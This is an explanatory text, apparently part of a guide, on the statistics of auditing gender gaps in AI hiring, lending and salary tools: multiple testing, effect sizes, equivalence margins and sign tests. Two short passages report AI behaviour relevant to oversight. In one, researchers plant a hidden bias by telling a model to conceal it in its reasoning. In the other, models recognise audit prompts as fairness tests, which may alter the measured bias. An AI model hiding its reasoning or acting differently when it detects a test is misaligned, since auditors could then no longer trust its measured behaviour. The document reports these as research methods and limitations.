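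In the audit by Gao and colleagues, the 0.18-point gap of Gemma 4 31B was not significant after Bonferroni correction. With 13 models, the Bonferroni limit is about 0.004, and the gap's p-value was 0.023 after allowing for clusters. The other nine gaps favouring women remained significant, as did the gap favouring men in GPT-3.5. The worked audit needs no correction because its plan specified one main result in advance, but that result would still have been significant after a Bonferroni correction for up to 24 tests.

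### A search through hundreds of possible biases

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) show how to search for a wide range of biases without too many false alarms. They had a language model read 30 applications for each of three tasks (hiring, loans and university admission) and suggest details that might sway a decision, such as gender, religion or writing style. Another model rewrote the applications in two versions that differed in one of these details. Seven models then decided on both versions and explained their reasoning. After removing duplicates and poorly made pairs, they had 90 details to test for hiring, 152 for loans and 79 for admission.

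Arcuschin and colleagues tested each detail with McNemar's test and a Bonferroni correction. To save money, they started with 200 applications and added more in stages. Checking the results at each stage creates another multiple-testing problem, because an auditor who checks five times and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05 has a false alarm rate of about 14%. The team therefore used a rule that required much stronger evidence early on. For a single test at the 5% level, it would require a p-value below about 0.0001 after a quarter of the data. They also dropped details that had less than a 1% chance of becoming significant. Stopping early saved about a third of the cost.

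They were looking for hidden biases, so they discarded any detail that the model often gave as a reason for its decision. This left 52 effects of 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points. Of these, 22 concerned gender, and all 22 favoured women, by 2.8 to 5.1 points in hiring, 1.5 to 2.8 in lending and 2.6 to 6.0 in university admission. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected Christopher Taylor because of a mediocre test score but admitted Christina Taylor with the same score and grades, with the explanation that the test might not reflect her ability.

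The 22 results are not independent, because the team tested gender in several ways, such as changing the pronouns or the first name. Four of the results come from Claude Sonnet 4 in hiring. If each combination of model and task is counted once, 13 of 21 showed a hidden gap favouring women. The other eight may still have a gap, since the team discarded gender effects that a model openly discussed.

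Of the 52 effects, 17 have 95% intervals that include zero, which seems odd after such strict tests. The team probably calculated the intervals with a formula for two unrelated groups, whereas McNemar's test uses the pairing. That formula would produce the same contradiction in the worked audit, with a p-value of 0.002 beside an interval from 1.1 points favouring men to 5.1 points favouring women.

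Arcuschin and colleagues consider their effect sizes lower bounds because strict tests discard borderline effects. I expect the effects that remain to be overestimated. If many details have a true effect of 3 points, those that pass a strict test will mostly be the ones whose measured effect chance has pushed above 3. Rewriting the applications adds uncertainty. When the team had the hiring applications rewritten three times for Gemma 3 12B, one test of gender gave gaps of 2.0, 2.0 and 0.2 points, all favouring women. A p-value from a single set of rewritten applications does not account for this variation.

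There is good evidence that the search finds real effects. When the team secretly instructed a model to favour certain applicants and hide this in its reasoning, the search detected 34 of 40 planted biases and got the direction right every time. Whether a gap counts as a finding also depends on the number of tests. In a separate run with 281 details, Gemma 2 9B approved loans for women 2.2 points more often than for men, with a p-value of 0.003. This is almost exactly the result of the worked audit, but the Bonferroni limit for 281 tests is 0.00018, so the team did not count it as a finding.

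### Why a large enough audit finds almost any gap

Arcuschin and colleagues paid about $3,500 for 2.29 million decisions on rewritten applications, or roughly $0.0015 each. At that price, an auditor could repeat the worked audit with 200,000 pairs (400,000 decisions) for about $600. Suppose 8% of the pairs are again discordant, and these 16,000 pairs split 8,200 to 7,800 in favour of women. The gap is only 0.2 percentage points, or two more invitations for women per thousand applicants of each gender. McNemar's statistic is 399² ÷ 16,000 = 9.95, and the p-value is again about 0.002.

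Two names are different inputs, so a model will rarely assign exactly the same probability of a "yes" to both. With enough requests, an auditor can make almost any gap statistically significant, even one that would change only one decision in ten thousand. In an audit that large, the confidence interval is much more useful than the p-value. For the 200,000 pairs, it runs from 0.08 to 0.32 points, which shows that the gap is real but very small.

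In the worked audit of 2,000 different résumés, the auditor can say that, with these ten prompt wordings, the tool advances women more often than otherwise identical men. The p-value does not justify the same claim about other prompts or models. It also does not show whether a 2-point gap is large enough to matter or whether the employer is discriminating, although American courts use a similar calculation as one piece of evidence.

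## Judging whether the gap is large enough to matter

The tool in the worked audit advances 52% of women and 50% of otherwise identical men. The employer could truthfully report that the gap is 2 percentage points, that women have a 4% better chance than men, or that the tool favors the woman in five of every eight pairs where its decisions differ. The first description sounds trivial and the last sounds serious, although all three describe the same 2,000 pairs of résumés.

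### Five measures of the same gap

| Measure | Calculation | Women 52%, men 50% | Women 4%, men 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | Women's rate minus men's rate | 2 points | 2 points |
| Impact ratio | Lower rate ÷ higher rate | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Odds ratio | Women's odds ÷ men's odds | 1.08 | 2.04 |
| Matched odds ratio | Pairs in which only the woman advances ÷ pairs in which only the man does | 1.67 | Depends on the pairs |
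| Cohen's h | Difference between the two values of 2 × arcsin(√rate) | 0.04 | 0.12 |

The odds of advancing are the probability of a "yes" divided by the probability of a "no". They are 0.52 ÷ 0.48 = 1.08 for women and 1 for men, so the odds ratio is 1.08. Cohen's h stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a change from 2% to 4% counts for more than a change from 50% to 52%. Employers will probably encounter the impact ratio first, because American regulators compare it with 0.8 under the four-fifths rule.

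The tool in the last column is much stricter. The gap is still 2 points, but the impact ratio is only 0.5. It would be correct to say either that men get two fewer interviews than women per hundred applications or that they are half as likely to get one. The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. A tool that advances 98% of women and 96% of men has an impact ratio of 0.98, but it rejects men twice as often as women.

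The same thing happens with published results. The racial gap in callbacks was fairly close in two experiments, at 3.2 points in Bertrand and Mullainathan's and 2.1 points in Kline, Rose and Walters's. But callbacks were rarer in the first, so its impact ratio was 0.67, against about 0.92 in the second. A model described only as 10% more likely to hire a woman than a man could have a gap of 5 points, if it hires half of the men, or 0.5 points, if it hires 5% of them. An audit should publish both groups' rates so that readers can calculate every measure in the table except the matched odds ratio.

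The matched odds ratio uses only the discordant pairs (100 ÷ 60 = 1.67). It is higher than the ordinary odds ratio because it leaves out the résumés on which both versions got the same decision. Suppose the tool always advances 840 of the 2,000 résumés, always rejects another 840, and gives inconsistent decisions on the remaining 320, advancing the male version 50% of the time and the female version 62.5%. On average, this would produce the counts in the worked audit. The gap would be 2 points for applicants as a whole but 12.5 points for borderline ones. Other patterns could produce the same counts, so the audit does not prove that the tool works this way, but the possibility is a good reason to look at borderline applicants separately.

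### Scores, salaries and the choice of standard deviation

For scores and salaries, the usual measure is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual values. If a model suggests average salaries of $87,000 for men and $85,000 for women, with a standard deviation of $20,000 across applicants, d is 0.1 in favour of men. Because d has no units, it can be used to compare a gap in dollars with a gap on a ten-point scale.

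The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling a d or h of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. He meant these labels for researchers who had no better basis for judging an effect, and they don't reflect what is at stake. The racial gap that Bertrand and Mullainathan found has an h of only 0.12, which is below Cohen's threshold for a small effect, yet it probably matters to most applicants with African-American names.

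With matched pairs, an auditor can divide the gap by either of two standard deviations, and the resulting effect sizes may differ widely. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, the study set in Japan, reports an effect size of 0.22 for its gap of 0.16 points favouring women. This is the gap divided by the standard deviation of the differences within pairs, which was about 0.74. Scores varied more between résumés, with standard deviations of roughly 1.3 to 1.7 depending on the model, and dividing by those gives an effect size of about 0.1.

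The within-pair figure also depends on how repeatable a model's answers are. When software removed the names, making both versions of a request identical, the differences between the two scores still had a standard deviation of 0.57. A more consistent model with the same 0.16-point gap would therefore have a larger effect size. The standard deviation between applicants is better for judging what a gap means for them, because they compete with each other.

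Even the ordinary d can mislead when a model gives nearly the same answer every time. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) had 13 versions of eight chatbots rate résumés out of 100. The fast version of Mistral's Le Chat rated a human resources résumé about 6 points lower with white men's names than with no name. Its ratings barely varied, so d was 6.9, more than eight times what Cohen called large. The fast version of Gemini lowered its rating of the same résumé by about 15 points for white men, but its ratings varied more, so its d was smaller. Ranking the two chatbots by d would put the smaller penalty first. White women lost less than white men, about 2 points with Le Chat and 5 with Gemini.

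### How a strict cut-off magnifies a small shift

When an employer selects everyone above a certain score, the effect of a gap depends on the cut-off. Suppose men's and women's scores are normally distributed with the same spread, and women score 0.1 standard deviations higher on average.

| Men who pass | Women who pass | Gap favouring women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.0% | 4.0 points | 0.93 |
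| 10% | 11.9% | 1.9 points | 0.84 |
| 1% | 1.3% | 0.3 points | 0.77 |

As the cut-off rises, the percentage-point gap in pass rates shrinks, but the impact ratio also falls. Far from the average, the curve drops so steeply that a slight shift greatly changes, in relative terms, the proportion of people beyond the cut-off. When only about the top 1% pass, a d of 0.1, half of what Cohen called small, is enough to bring the ratio below 0.8.

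These figures assume that men's and women's scores are equally spread out. If the standard deviation for men were 5% larger, only 0.96% of women would pass a cut-off that 1% of men pass. The tool would then slightly favour men at that cut-off, while still favouring women by 4 points at the middle one. An auditor who knows the employer's cut-off should therefore count how many men and women pass it instead of estimating the pass rates from d.

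In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) converted gaps in scores into differences in the chance of being hired. They collected real résumés for 20 entry-level jobs and randomly recombined the work experience, education and skills into about 361,000 fictitious résumés. They gave each résumé one name, typical of a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman or a white man. The four groups should be almost equally qualified because there are so many random résumés, even though the résumés are not matched pairs.

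In the 2024 preprint, An and colleagues tested only GPT-3.5, which scored the résumés from 0 to 100. Women scored 0.45 points higher than men on average. Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. The gap in favour of women was therefore about three times as large among Black applicants (0.68 points) as among white applicants.

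The team then assumed that an employer would hire everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants. Compared with white men, Black women were 1.7 percentage points more likely to reach this cut-off, white women were 1.4 points more likely, and Black men were 1.4 points less likely. Women were thus 1.4 points ahead of men among white applicants and 3.1 points ahead among Black applicants, for impact ratios of about 0.96 and 0.91.

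An average gap of a fraction of a point out of 100 can change the outcome for one to three applicants in a hundred because GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five. If it had used no other scores, an average gap of 0.22 points could mean that 4 or 5 women in a hundred scored one step higher than equally qualified men, and some of those steps would be from 75 to 80.

The published study covers five models and reports differences of roughly 1 to 3 percentage points in the chance of being hired. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the team's summary on VoxDev, reports that all five models scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men lower than white men. The models are now old, and the researchers chose the cut-off of 80, so these results are better evidence of how scores turn into decisions than of what a current tool would do.

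### What to compare the gap with

An employer who replaces recruiters with a tool needs to know whether the tool treats men and women more equally than the recruiters did. The 2-point gap in the worked audit would be ordinary among the companies that Kline, Rose and Walters tested, whose gaps varied around zero with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. But those companies contacted only about a quarter of applicants, so a 2-point gap would have changed an applicant's chances proportionally more than in the audit.

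However, a man who applies to several companies will meet some recruiters who favour women and others who favour men. If those companies all used the same tool, he might meet the same preference everywhere. A gap that is tolerable in one company's recruiters may therefore be more harmful in a product that thousands of companies use.

Another way to judge a gap is to see how much the answer changes with other details that should make no difference. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) did this with four versions of ChatGPT in June 2024, submitting 98,800 prompts to each. The prompts asked for an opening salary offer for a recent graduate joining Google. They varied the graduate's pronouns, university and major, and were written as if from either the graduate or the hiring manager.

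| Change in the prompt | Average change in suggested salary |
|---|---|
| "She/her" to "he/him", graduate asking | $940 higher |
| No university to Hogwarts, Harry Potter's school | $1,397 higher |
| No major to "Xyzzy", an invented subject | $2,030 lower |
| University of Phoenix-Online to Harvard | $11,565 higher |
| History to computer science | $18,549 higher |
| Hiring manager asking to graduate asking | $15,739 higher |

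When the graduate asked, all four versions suggested higher salaries for men, by $783 to $1,324, or about 1% of the salary. When the hiring manager asked, no version had a significant gap between "he" and "she". The choice of version affected the suggested salary far more than gender did, since GPT-4o suggested $34,028 more to graduates than the oldest version.

The gender gap can be harmful even though major and university have large effects on salary. An employer may have good reasons to pay a computer scientist more than a historian, but not to pay a man more than a woman. Hogwarts and Xyzzy are better comparisons because neither can justify a different salary. Measured against them, the gender gap was no larger than ChatGPT's other mistakes. But those mistakes would rarely arise with real applicants, and they affect men and women alike, whereas the gender gap disadvantages the same group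 each time.

It also helps to check how strongly a model's ratings respond to relevant qualifications. In Webster's tests for a human resources job, the fast version of ChatGPT gave 83 points to a résumé from that field, 61 to one from fraud prevention and 24 to one from finance. A one-point gap between men and women would be small compared with these differences. The fast version of Grok gave the same three résumés 92, 92 and 89. It also showed no gap between men and women on the human resources résumé, but that offers little reassurance because it rated unsuitable applicants about as highly as suitable ones.

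*White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) compared the effects of gender and education on ratings from 18 newer models. For hiring, 16 models rated applicants with a degree significantly higher than those without, while 8 rated women significantly higher than men. For credit, 10 models favored applicants with a degree and 10 favored women. These counts do not measure how large the effects were, and some effects may be due to chance because the tests were not corrected for multiple comparisons. Still, it is a warning sign if gender affects credit ratings in about as many models as education does.

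How much a gap matters depends on what each person stands to lose. A 2-point gap matters more for admission to intensive care than for an invitation to a webinar. For a salary, the auditor can state the loss in dollars and as a share of pay. The average gap of $899 that Keita and colleagues found for GPT-4o-mini would cost a woman about $36,000 over forty years if an employer paid exactly what the model estimated and the gap never changed. For an interview, the loss depends on how often interviews lead to jobs. If one in ten does, a 2-point gap in interviews becomes a gap of about 0.2 points in job offers.

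Whether a gap is large enough to matter depends partly on how many people it affects. In a survey reported by HR Dive, a third of 2,131 adults had asked AI about their salary, a raise, a bonus or how to negotiate. Even a gap too small for any one of them to notice could add up to a lot of money.

Such totals are easy to exaggerate. VoxDev's article applies the GPT-3.5 results to the American labour force and concludes that they could affect about 820,000 white women, 190,000 Black women and 150,000 Black men. Dividing these numbers by the gaps of 1.4, 1.7 and 1.4 percentage points gives about 59, 11 and 11 million people, so the calculation seems to count nearly every worker in these groups as someone GPT-3.5 screens once for a job, with a cut-off of 80. A more useful total would start from the number of applicants such a tool actually screens.

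### Whether small gaps add up

A small gap can add up across many people. If a million women a year ask a chatbot what salary to request, and its answers are $1,000 lower than they would be for men, the women could together lose $1 billion a year. Geiger and colleagues point to the anchoring effect, the tendency of the first figure in a negotiation to influence the rest of it. A woman who opens with a lower request may never recover the difference.

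Small gaps can also accumulate over one person's career. *Why so Few, Still?*, a review of the obstacles facing women of colour in universities, cites a computer simulation that lowered women's performance evaluations by 1%. Once new employees had replaced all the original ones, men held 65% of the highest positions.

Repeated selection can turn a small gap into a large one. If evaluations average 70 points with a standard deviation of 7, a 1% gap in favour of men is 0.7 points, or 0.1 standard deviations (d = 0.1). If about the top tenth are promoted each time, women's promotion rate is 0.84 times men's. After four such promotions, women are half as likely as men to have reached the top (0.84⁴ = 0.50), so men hold two thirds of the highest positions if equal numbers of men and women started. The same 1% gap would matter less if evaluations varied more widely. The result also requires the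 gap to favour men at every promotion, but a woman who uses several AI tools may get a lower salary suggestion from one and a higher hiring score from another.

The main objection to adding up gaps this way is that a model's answer doesn't determine the outcome. Someone who asks for salary advice may ignore it, ask a friend or look up what others earn, and the employer may refuse the request. If only 20% of the million women follow the advice, and asking for $1,000 less costs each of them $500 in pay, the total loss is $100 million instead of $1 billion. Geiger and colleagues measured what ChatGPT suggested, not what anyone then asked for or earned, so we can't tell from their study which figure is closer.

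This objection is strong for advice but weak for automated screening. When software rejects everyone below a set score, the gap takes full effect whether or not anyone trusts the model. If a recruiter reads every application and treats the score as one opinion among several, the strength of the objection is somewhere in between, and the employer can gauge it by checking how often recruiters overrule the tool.

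In the worked audit, whether the 2-point gap matters therefore depends on the employer's figures. If 5,000 men apply each year and the tool's decisions are final, 100 fewer men get an interview than if the tool advanced them at the same rate as women. If one interview in ten leads to a job, ten fewer men are hired each year. An employer who considers this too many should set the margin, the smallest gap that would matter, below 2 points before seeing the results.

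## Showing that a gap is absent or negligible

Suppose the employer tries a second invented tool on the same 2,000 pairs of résumés. It also decides differently about the two versions in 160 pairs, favouring the woman in 82 and the man in 78. The gap is 0.2 percentage points in favour of women, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.8. The seller can't use this high p-value to claim that the tool treats men and women equally, because a small audit can produce one even when there is a considerable gap.

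With 200 pairs instead of 2,000, for example, the first tool might have favoured the woman in 10 pairs and the man in 6. Its gap would still be 2 points, but the p-value would be 0.45. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains that such a result is an absence of evidence for a difference, and that researchers routinely mistake it for evidence of no difference.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, the study set in Japan, found that four of its five models significantly favoured women. The fifth, Llama 3.3 70B, also favoured women, but its effect size of 0.07 narrowly missed significance (p = 0.085). With roughly 600 pairs per model, the data are compatible with a gap for Llama of anywhere from about zero to 0.15, the size of DeepSeek-V3's significant gap. An employer would therefore have very little evidence for choosing Llama as the one fair model.

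### The smallest gap the audit could detect

Anyone who reports a non-significant gap should also report how large a gap the audit would probably have found. By convention, this is the gap that a test at the 5% level detects 80% of the time:

detectable gap = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × 0.63 = 1.8 points.

An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. The true gap must be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold for chance to pull the estimate below it only 20% of the time. If the second tool favoured one gender by 1 point, an audit of this size would miss it about two times in three.

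The detectable gap is calculated from the audit's design, without using its result. An estimate of 1.1 points favouring women would also have been non-significant with 2,000 pairs, but it would be much weaker evidence of equal treatment than an estimate of 0.2. An equivalence test accounts for this difference.

### Testing against a margin

No test can show that a gap is exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* points out, but a test can show that it is too small to matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the usual procedure, which consists of two one-sided tests. For the second tool, it works as follows:

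1. Before seeing the data, the auditor sets the margin, here 2 points.
2. The auditor tests whether the data rule out a gap of 2 points or more in favour of women. The estimate is (2 − 0.2) ÷ 0.63 = 2.8 standard errors below that limit, so p is about 0.002.
3. The auditor does the same for a gap of 2 points or more in favour of men. The estimate is (2 + 0.2) ÷ 0.63 = 3.5 standard errors away, and p is smaller still.
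4. If both p-values are below 0.05, the auditor can call the gap negligible.

A quicker way to get the same answer is to check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% because each of the two tests leaves out 5% at one end. For the second tool, the interval runs from 0.8 points favouring men to 1.2 points favouring women, so the tool passes. It would fail with a margin of 1 point, since the estimate is only 1.3 standard errors from the nearer limit and p is 0.10. Failing would mean that the audit is too small to rule out a gap larger than 1 point, not that it has shown such a gap exists.

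If the true gap is zero, an auditor who wants an 80% chance of passing needs about

(1.645 + 1.28)² × share of discordant pairs ÷ margin²

pairs. With 8% discordant pairs and a margin of 1 point, that is 8.56 × 0.08 ÷ 0.01², or about 6,850 pairs. A margin of 2 points needs only a quarter as many. At the price Arcuschin and colleagues paid per decision, the larger audit would cost about $20.

In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) gives a similar formula for checking whether a model still answers as accurately after it is compressed to reduce running costs. Singh uses 0.84 instead of 1.28, overlooking that the estimate must be far enough from both limits. The resulting sample sizes give a 60% chance of passing, not the stated 80%.

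Singh's data also show that evaluations are often inconclusive. In 309 comparisons between newer compressed models and their originals, 53 showed that accuracy was the same to within 2 points and 19 showed a significant difference, but 240 showed neither. None of the 16 published equivalence claims that Singh examined had stated a margin in advance. If the margin isn't fixed beforehand, a seller can look at the interval first and then choose a margin that the product passes.

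Another solution is to report the smallest margin the data support and let readers compare it with their own. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of whether language models can report on their own computation, does this. For the second tool, the smallest margin is 1.2 points, which is the end of the 90% interval farther from zero.

### When a gap is both real and negligible

The first tool's gap of 2 points is significantly different from zero. Its 90% interval runs from 1.0 to 3.0 points favouring women, so the gap also passes an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points. The two results are compatible because the first test rules out a gap of zero and the second rules out a gap of 5 points or more.

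| | First tool | Second tool | First tool, only 200 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap favouring women | 2.0 points | 0.2 points | 2.0 points |
| 90% interval | 1.0 to 3.0 favouring women | 0.8 favouring men to 1.2 favouring women | 1.3 favouring men to 5.3 favouring women |
| Significantly different from zero | Yes | No | No |
| Passes a margin of 5 points | Yes | Yes | No |
| Passes a margin of 2 points | No | Yes | No |
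| Passes a margin of 1 point | No | No | No |

The last column shows the case to watch for in published audits. An auditor who looked only at significance would put the small audit of the first tool in the same category as the audit of the second, although the small audit can't rule out a gap as large as 5 points.

Equivalence tests are also useful for checking whether a gap has changed. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide how much to invest in a startup, and varied the founder's gender through the first name and pronouns. GPT-4.1 favoured women with an effect size of 0.18 in September 2025 and 0.22 a year later. The change was not significant, but that alone doesn't show that the gap was stable. An equivalence test ruled out a change of 0.20 or more, but could not rule out one of 0.10.

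### A large audit that found no gap

Vohra and Ravikiran's September 2026 audit is one of the few that planned for a null result. They wanted to know whether a pattern Lukk had found in requests for charity also appeared in hiring, lending and medical triage. In Lukk's data, models favoured ethnic minorities when rating requests one at a time but placed some minorities below white applicants when ranking requests side by side.

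Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3. Each of the three domains had twelve applications, which appeared under 40 names from four racial groups. Half of the names were women's. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in sets of four. Vohra and Ravikiran chose their main test before collecting the data. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing.

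They report that, relative to men, the models treated women better in ratings than in rankings by 0.03 standard deviations in hiring and 0.01 in lending, and worse by 0.01 in triage. None of the 95% intervals extends more than 0.20 from zero. This is good evidence that the choice between rating and ranking did not greatly change the gender gap. But it does not bound the gap itself, because a model that favoured women equally in both formats would also show no difference. More direct evidence comes from the rankings, where the largest estimated effect for any group in any domain, including women, was 0.049 standard deviations.

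Vohra and Ravikiran also ran equivalence tests, with margins of 0.090 rating points and 0.067 rank positions, the sizes of two racial gaps in Lukk's study. In hiring, the models rated applications with Black names 0.047 points higher than those with white names, and the data ruled out a gap above 0.084 points, just inside the margin. The first sample of hiring rankings was too small and could only rule out gaps above 0.174 positions. They then collected additional rankings, four times as many as in the first sample, which lowered this bound to 0.052, below the margin. They disclose that they decided to do this after seeing the first estimate, which weakens the result somewhat because it gave the test a second chance to pass. In lending and triage, the rankings could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.13 and 0.23 positions respectively, well above the margin.

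These bounds are for race. The same data should give tighter bounds for gender, because half the names are women's and only a quarter are Black. But without an equivalence test, a null result for women is weaker evidence than one would expect from an audit of this size.

### Planting a gap to see whether the audit finds it

An audit can also miss a gap because the software drops the names, the analysis mixes up the groups, or something else is broken. Auditors can check for some of these faults by planting a gap of known size. For the second tool, the auditor could change the answers for 40 randomly chosen women from "no" to "yes", which adds 2 points, and confirm that the analysis now reports 2.2.

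Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of four sizes in the triage rankings. They recovered 0.03 of a planted 0.05, 0.08 of 0.10, 0.19 of 0.25 and 0.48 of 0.50. The estimates rose with the planted sizes, but only the two largest were distinguishable from zero. The check therefore supports the claim that these rankings had no large gap, but not that they had no small one. Morla and colleagues ran a similar check with a single large disparity.

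Changing finished answers tests only the analysis, so it would not show whether the model received the names. Secretly instructing the model to favour one group, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, tests every step from the prompt to the final calculation.

Vohra and Ravikiran also had a false alarm in their own audit. As described earlier, one set of prompts seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants, but only because the rotation of names had matched them with weaker applications. If an auditor repeatedly goes through twelve applications in a fixed order while the names rotate through four groups, each application always gets a name from the same group, because twelve is a multiple of four. When Vohra and Ravikiran reassigned the names so that every application had equally many from each group, the gap shrank to 0.01 points.

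Listing an application first raised its ranking by an estimated 0.094 standard deviations, about twice the largest demographic effect of the names. The estimates are too uncertain to establish which effect is larger.

### How far the null result reaches

The audit signalled gender only through names, and Tonneau and colleagues found that other cues can produce different gaps. It also used only twelve applications per domain. If a model favours one gender only among borderline candidates or in certain occupations, the audit may have barely tested those cases, however many requests it made. Four of the five models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, whereas an employer might leave it on.

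The models may also have detected the test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed them requests from the audit and asked them to pick the likely purpose from a list. When a set of applications differed only in the name, the models picked a test of fairness every time. But they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the list may have suggested the answer. In open-ended answers, the models called 89% of the sets with different names a fairness or bias test, and none of the single applications. Gao and Kreiss's experiments suggest that even wording that resembles a test can change the measured bias.

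The models always gave equal ranks to applications that differed only in name or only in hobby. These ties are poor evidence of how a model treats men and women whose applications differ. The ratings of single applications are better evidence because the models rarely seem to have treated them as a test, although Gemini chose "fairness" from the list for 96% of those too.

This audit's null result in hiring, lending and triage does not show that a model will also treat men and women equally when it decides on investments. Facchini's 16 runs, with models from five providers, all favoured female founders, with effect sizes from 0.07 to 0.54. Every run used the same 36 names, so a peculiarity of those names could recur each time, which makes the agreement between runs weaker evidence. Still, some of the effects are large, and the newest models did not have smaller gaps than the old ones.

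### Who should set the margin

Auditors often choose the margin themselves. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026), a study of a speech detector, required that the detector's accuracy for male and female speakers differ by no more than 2 percentage points, with 99% confidence. The confidence level is demanding, but whether a 2-point gap is acceptable depends on what happens to speakers the detector misclassifies.

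A margin borrowed from earlier results has the same weakness. The gaps in Lukk's study are a sensible benchmark for whether his findings generalise, but they are not based on the harm to an applicant. *Relative Bias* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2025) takes the margin from the spread among other models, so a model that favoured women by 5 points would pass if all the others did too.

Medical researchers have a better method of choosing a margin. For patients with back pain, they use 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale because patients say they feel slightly better after a change of that size. The equivalent for hiring would be to start from the number of interviews or jobs that one gender loses and let applicants help decide how many are too many.

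A developer and a regulator may reasonably choose different margins. The developer sells one model for many purposes, and every false alarm may delay a release or lead to retraining that makes the model worse at something else. The regulator has to consider the applicants at every company that uses the model. But the developer also gains from a wide margin, which is a good reason not to let it set the margin alone.

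A developer and a regulator may want different tests even if they use the same margin. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, distinguish between certifying a violation, where a false accusation is the worse mistake, and screening for possible violations, where missing one is worse. A developer that checks its model before release should screen, since a false alarm at that stage leads only to another round of tests. A regulator that intends to fine someone needs the stronger evidence required to certify a violation.

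The burden of proof can matter more than the margin. Suppose the margin is 2 points. The first tool's 90% interval, from 1.0 to 3.0, includes gaps on both sides of that margin. A regulator who has to prove that the gap is too large will fail, and so will an employer who has to prove that it is small enough. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) would place the burden on the company by requiring an equivalence test, but it also allows a verdict of "insufficient information" besides pass and fail. That would be the right verdict here, and the remedy is to test more résumés.

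## Checking whether the gap keeps its direction

To check whether a gap depends on one choice in the design, the auditor has to change the names, the prompt, the occupation and the model, and see whether the gap still favours the same gender. Testing more résumés with the same design doesn't show this. If the gap keeps its direction with different names, a quirk of the original list can't explain it.

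A gap can keep its direction while its size changes. The salary gap that Keita and colleagues found was nearly three times as large for some combinations of model and role as for others, but it always favoured men.

### Counting directions with the sign test

The sign test measures how surprising such agreement is. If models had no common tendency, each gap would be as likely to favour men as women. The p-value is the chance that all four gaps would favour women (1 in 16) plus the chance that all four would favour men (also 1 in 16), which is 0.125.

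| Gaps in the same direction | Calculation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 2 × 1 ÷ 16 | 0.125 |
| 6 of 6 | 2 × 1 ÷ 64 | 0.03 |
| 8 of 10 | 2 × 56 ÷ 1,024 | 0.11 |
| 9 of 10 | 2 × 11 ÷ 1,024 | 0.02 |

With fewer than six gaps, even complete agreement is not significant at the 5% level.

The sign test ignores the size and precision of each gap, so it wastes a lot of information. The worked audit used ten wordings of the prompt with 200 pairs each. Suppose the tool's true gap is 2 points in favour of women with every wording. With 200 pairs, each measured gap has a standard error of about 2 points, so one or two of the ten wordings will probably show a gap favouring men by chance. If two do, the sign test gives a p-value of 0.11, whereas McNemar's test on all 2,000 pairs gives 0.002.

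Counting how many of the ten wordings produced a significant gap would be worse than counting directions. On average, fewer than two would, and the auditor might report that eight out of ten tests had found nothing. McKenzie and Brennan (2024), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of the handbook that medical researchers use for combining studies, call this kind of counting unacceptable. Counting directions has critics too. Nikolakopoulos, in *Misuse of the sign test in narrative synthesis of evidence*, argues that the results of different studies do not follow the coin-toss distribution that the sign test assumes. With language models, the main problem is that the results from different wordings are not independent.

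### Why ten models are not ten independent witnesses

Developers train their models on much of the same public text and adjust them with similar methods. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, so the models tended to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions. Overlapping training data is one likely cause.

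*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer and that their errors in assessing résumés are also correlated. More accurate models had more similar errors. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Neither study measured gender gaps, but common training data could easily give models a common gender preference, which would make the sign test misleading. Suppose each model's gap is the sum of a part shared by all models and a part of its own, both normally distributed around zero with the same spread. The gaps of any two models would have a correlation of 0.5. Four models would all favour the same gender 40% of the time, compared with 12.5% if their gaps were independent. Six models would do so 29% of the time, compared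 with 3%.

The shared preference in this example is real and affects the users of all six models. But it has one cause instead of six, so a seventh model with different training might not have it. Agreement between models from different developers is therefore better evidence than agreement between several versions of GPT, though still weaker than the sign test suggests.

### When an average hides opposite gaps

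Gaps are heterogeneous if they differ between models, occupations or prompts by more than chance would explain. An average can then be badly misleading. Suppose half of the résumés in the worked audit were for nursing jobs and half for warehouse jobs, with these discordant pairs:

| Résumés | Only the woman advances | Only the man advances | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 for nursing | 90 | 10 | 8 points favouring women |
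| 1,000 for warehouse work | 10 | 50 | 4 points favouring men |
| All 2,000 | 100 | 60 | 2 points favouring women |

The two gaps differ by 12 points, about ten times the standard error of that difference, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The average gap of 2 points favouring women is correct, but it would mislead an employer who used the tool only for warehouse jobs, where the gap favours men.

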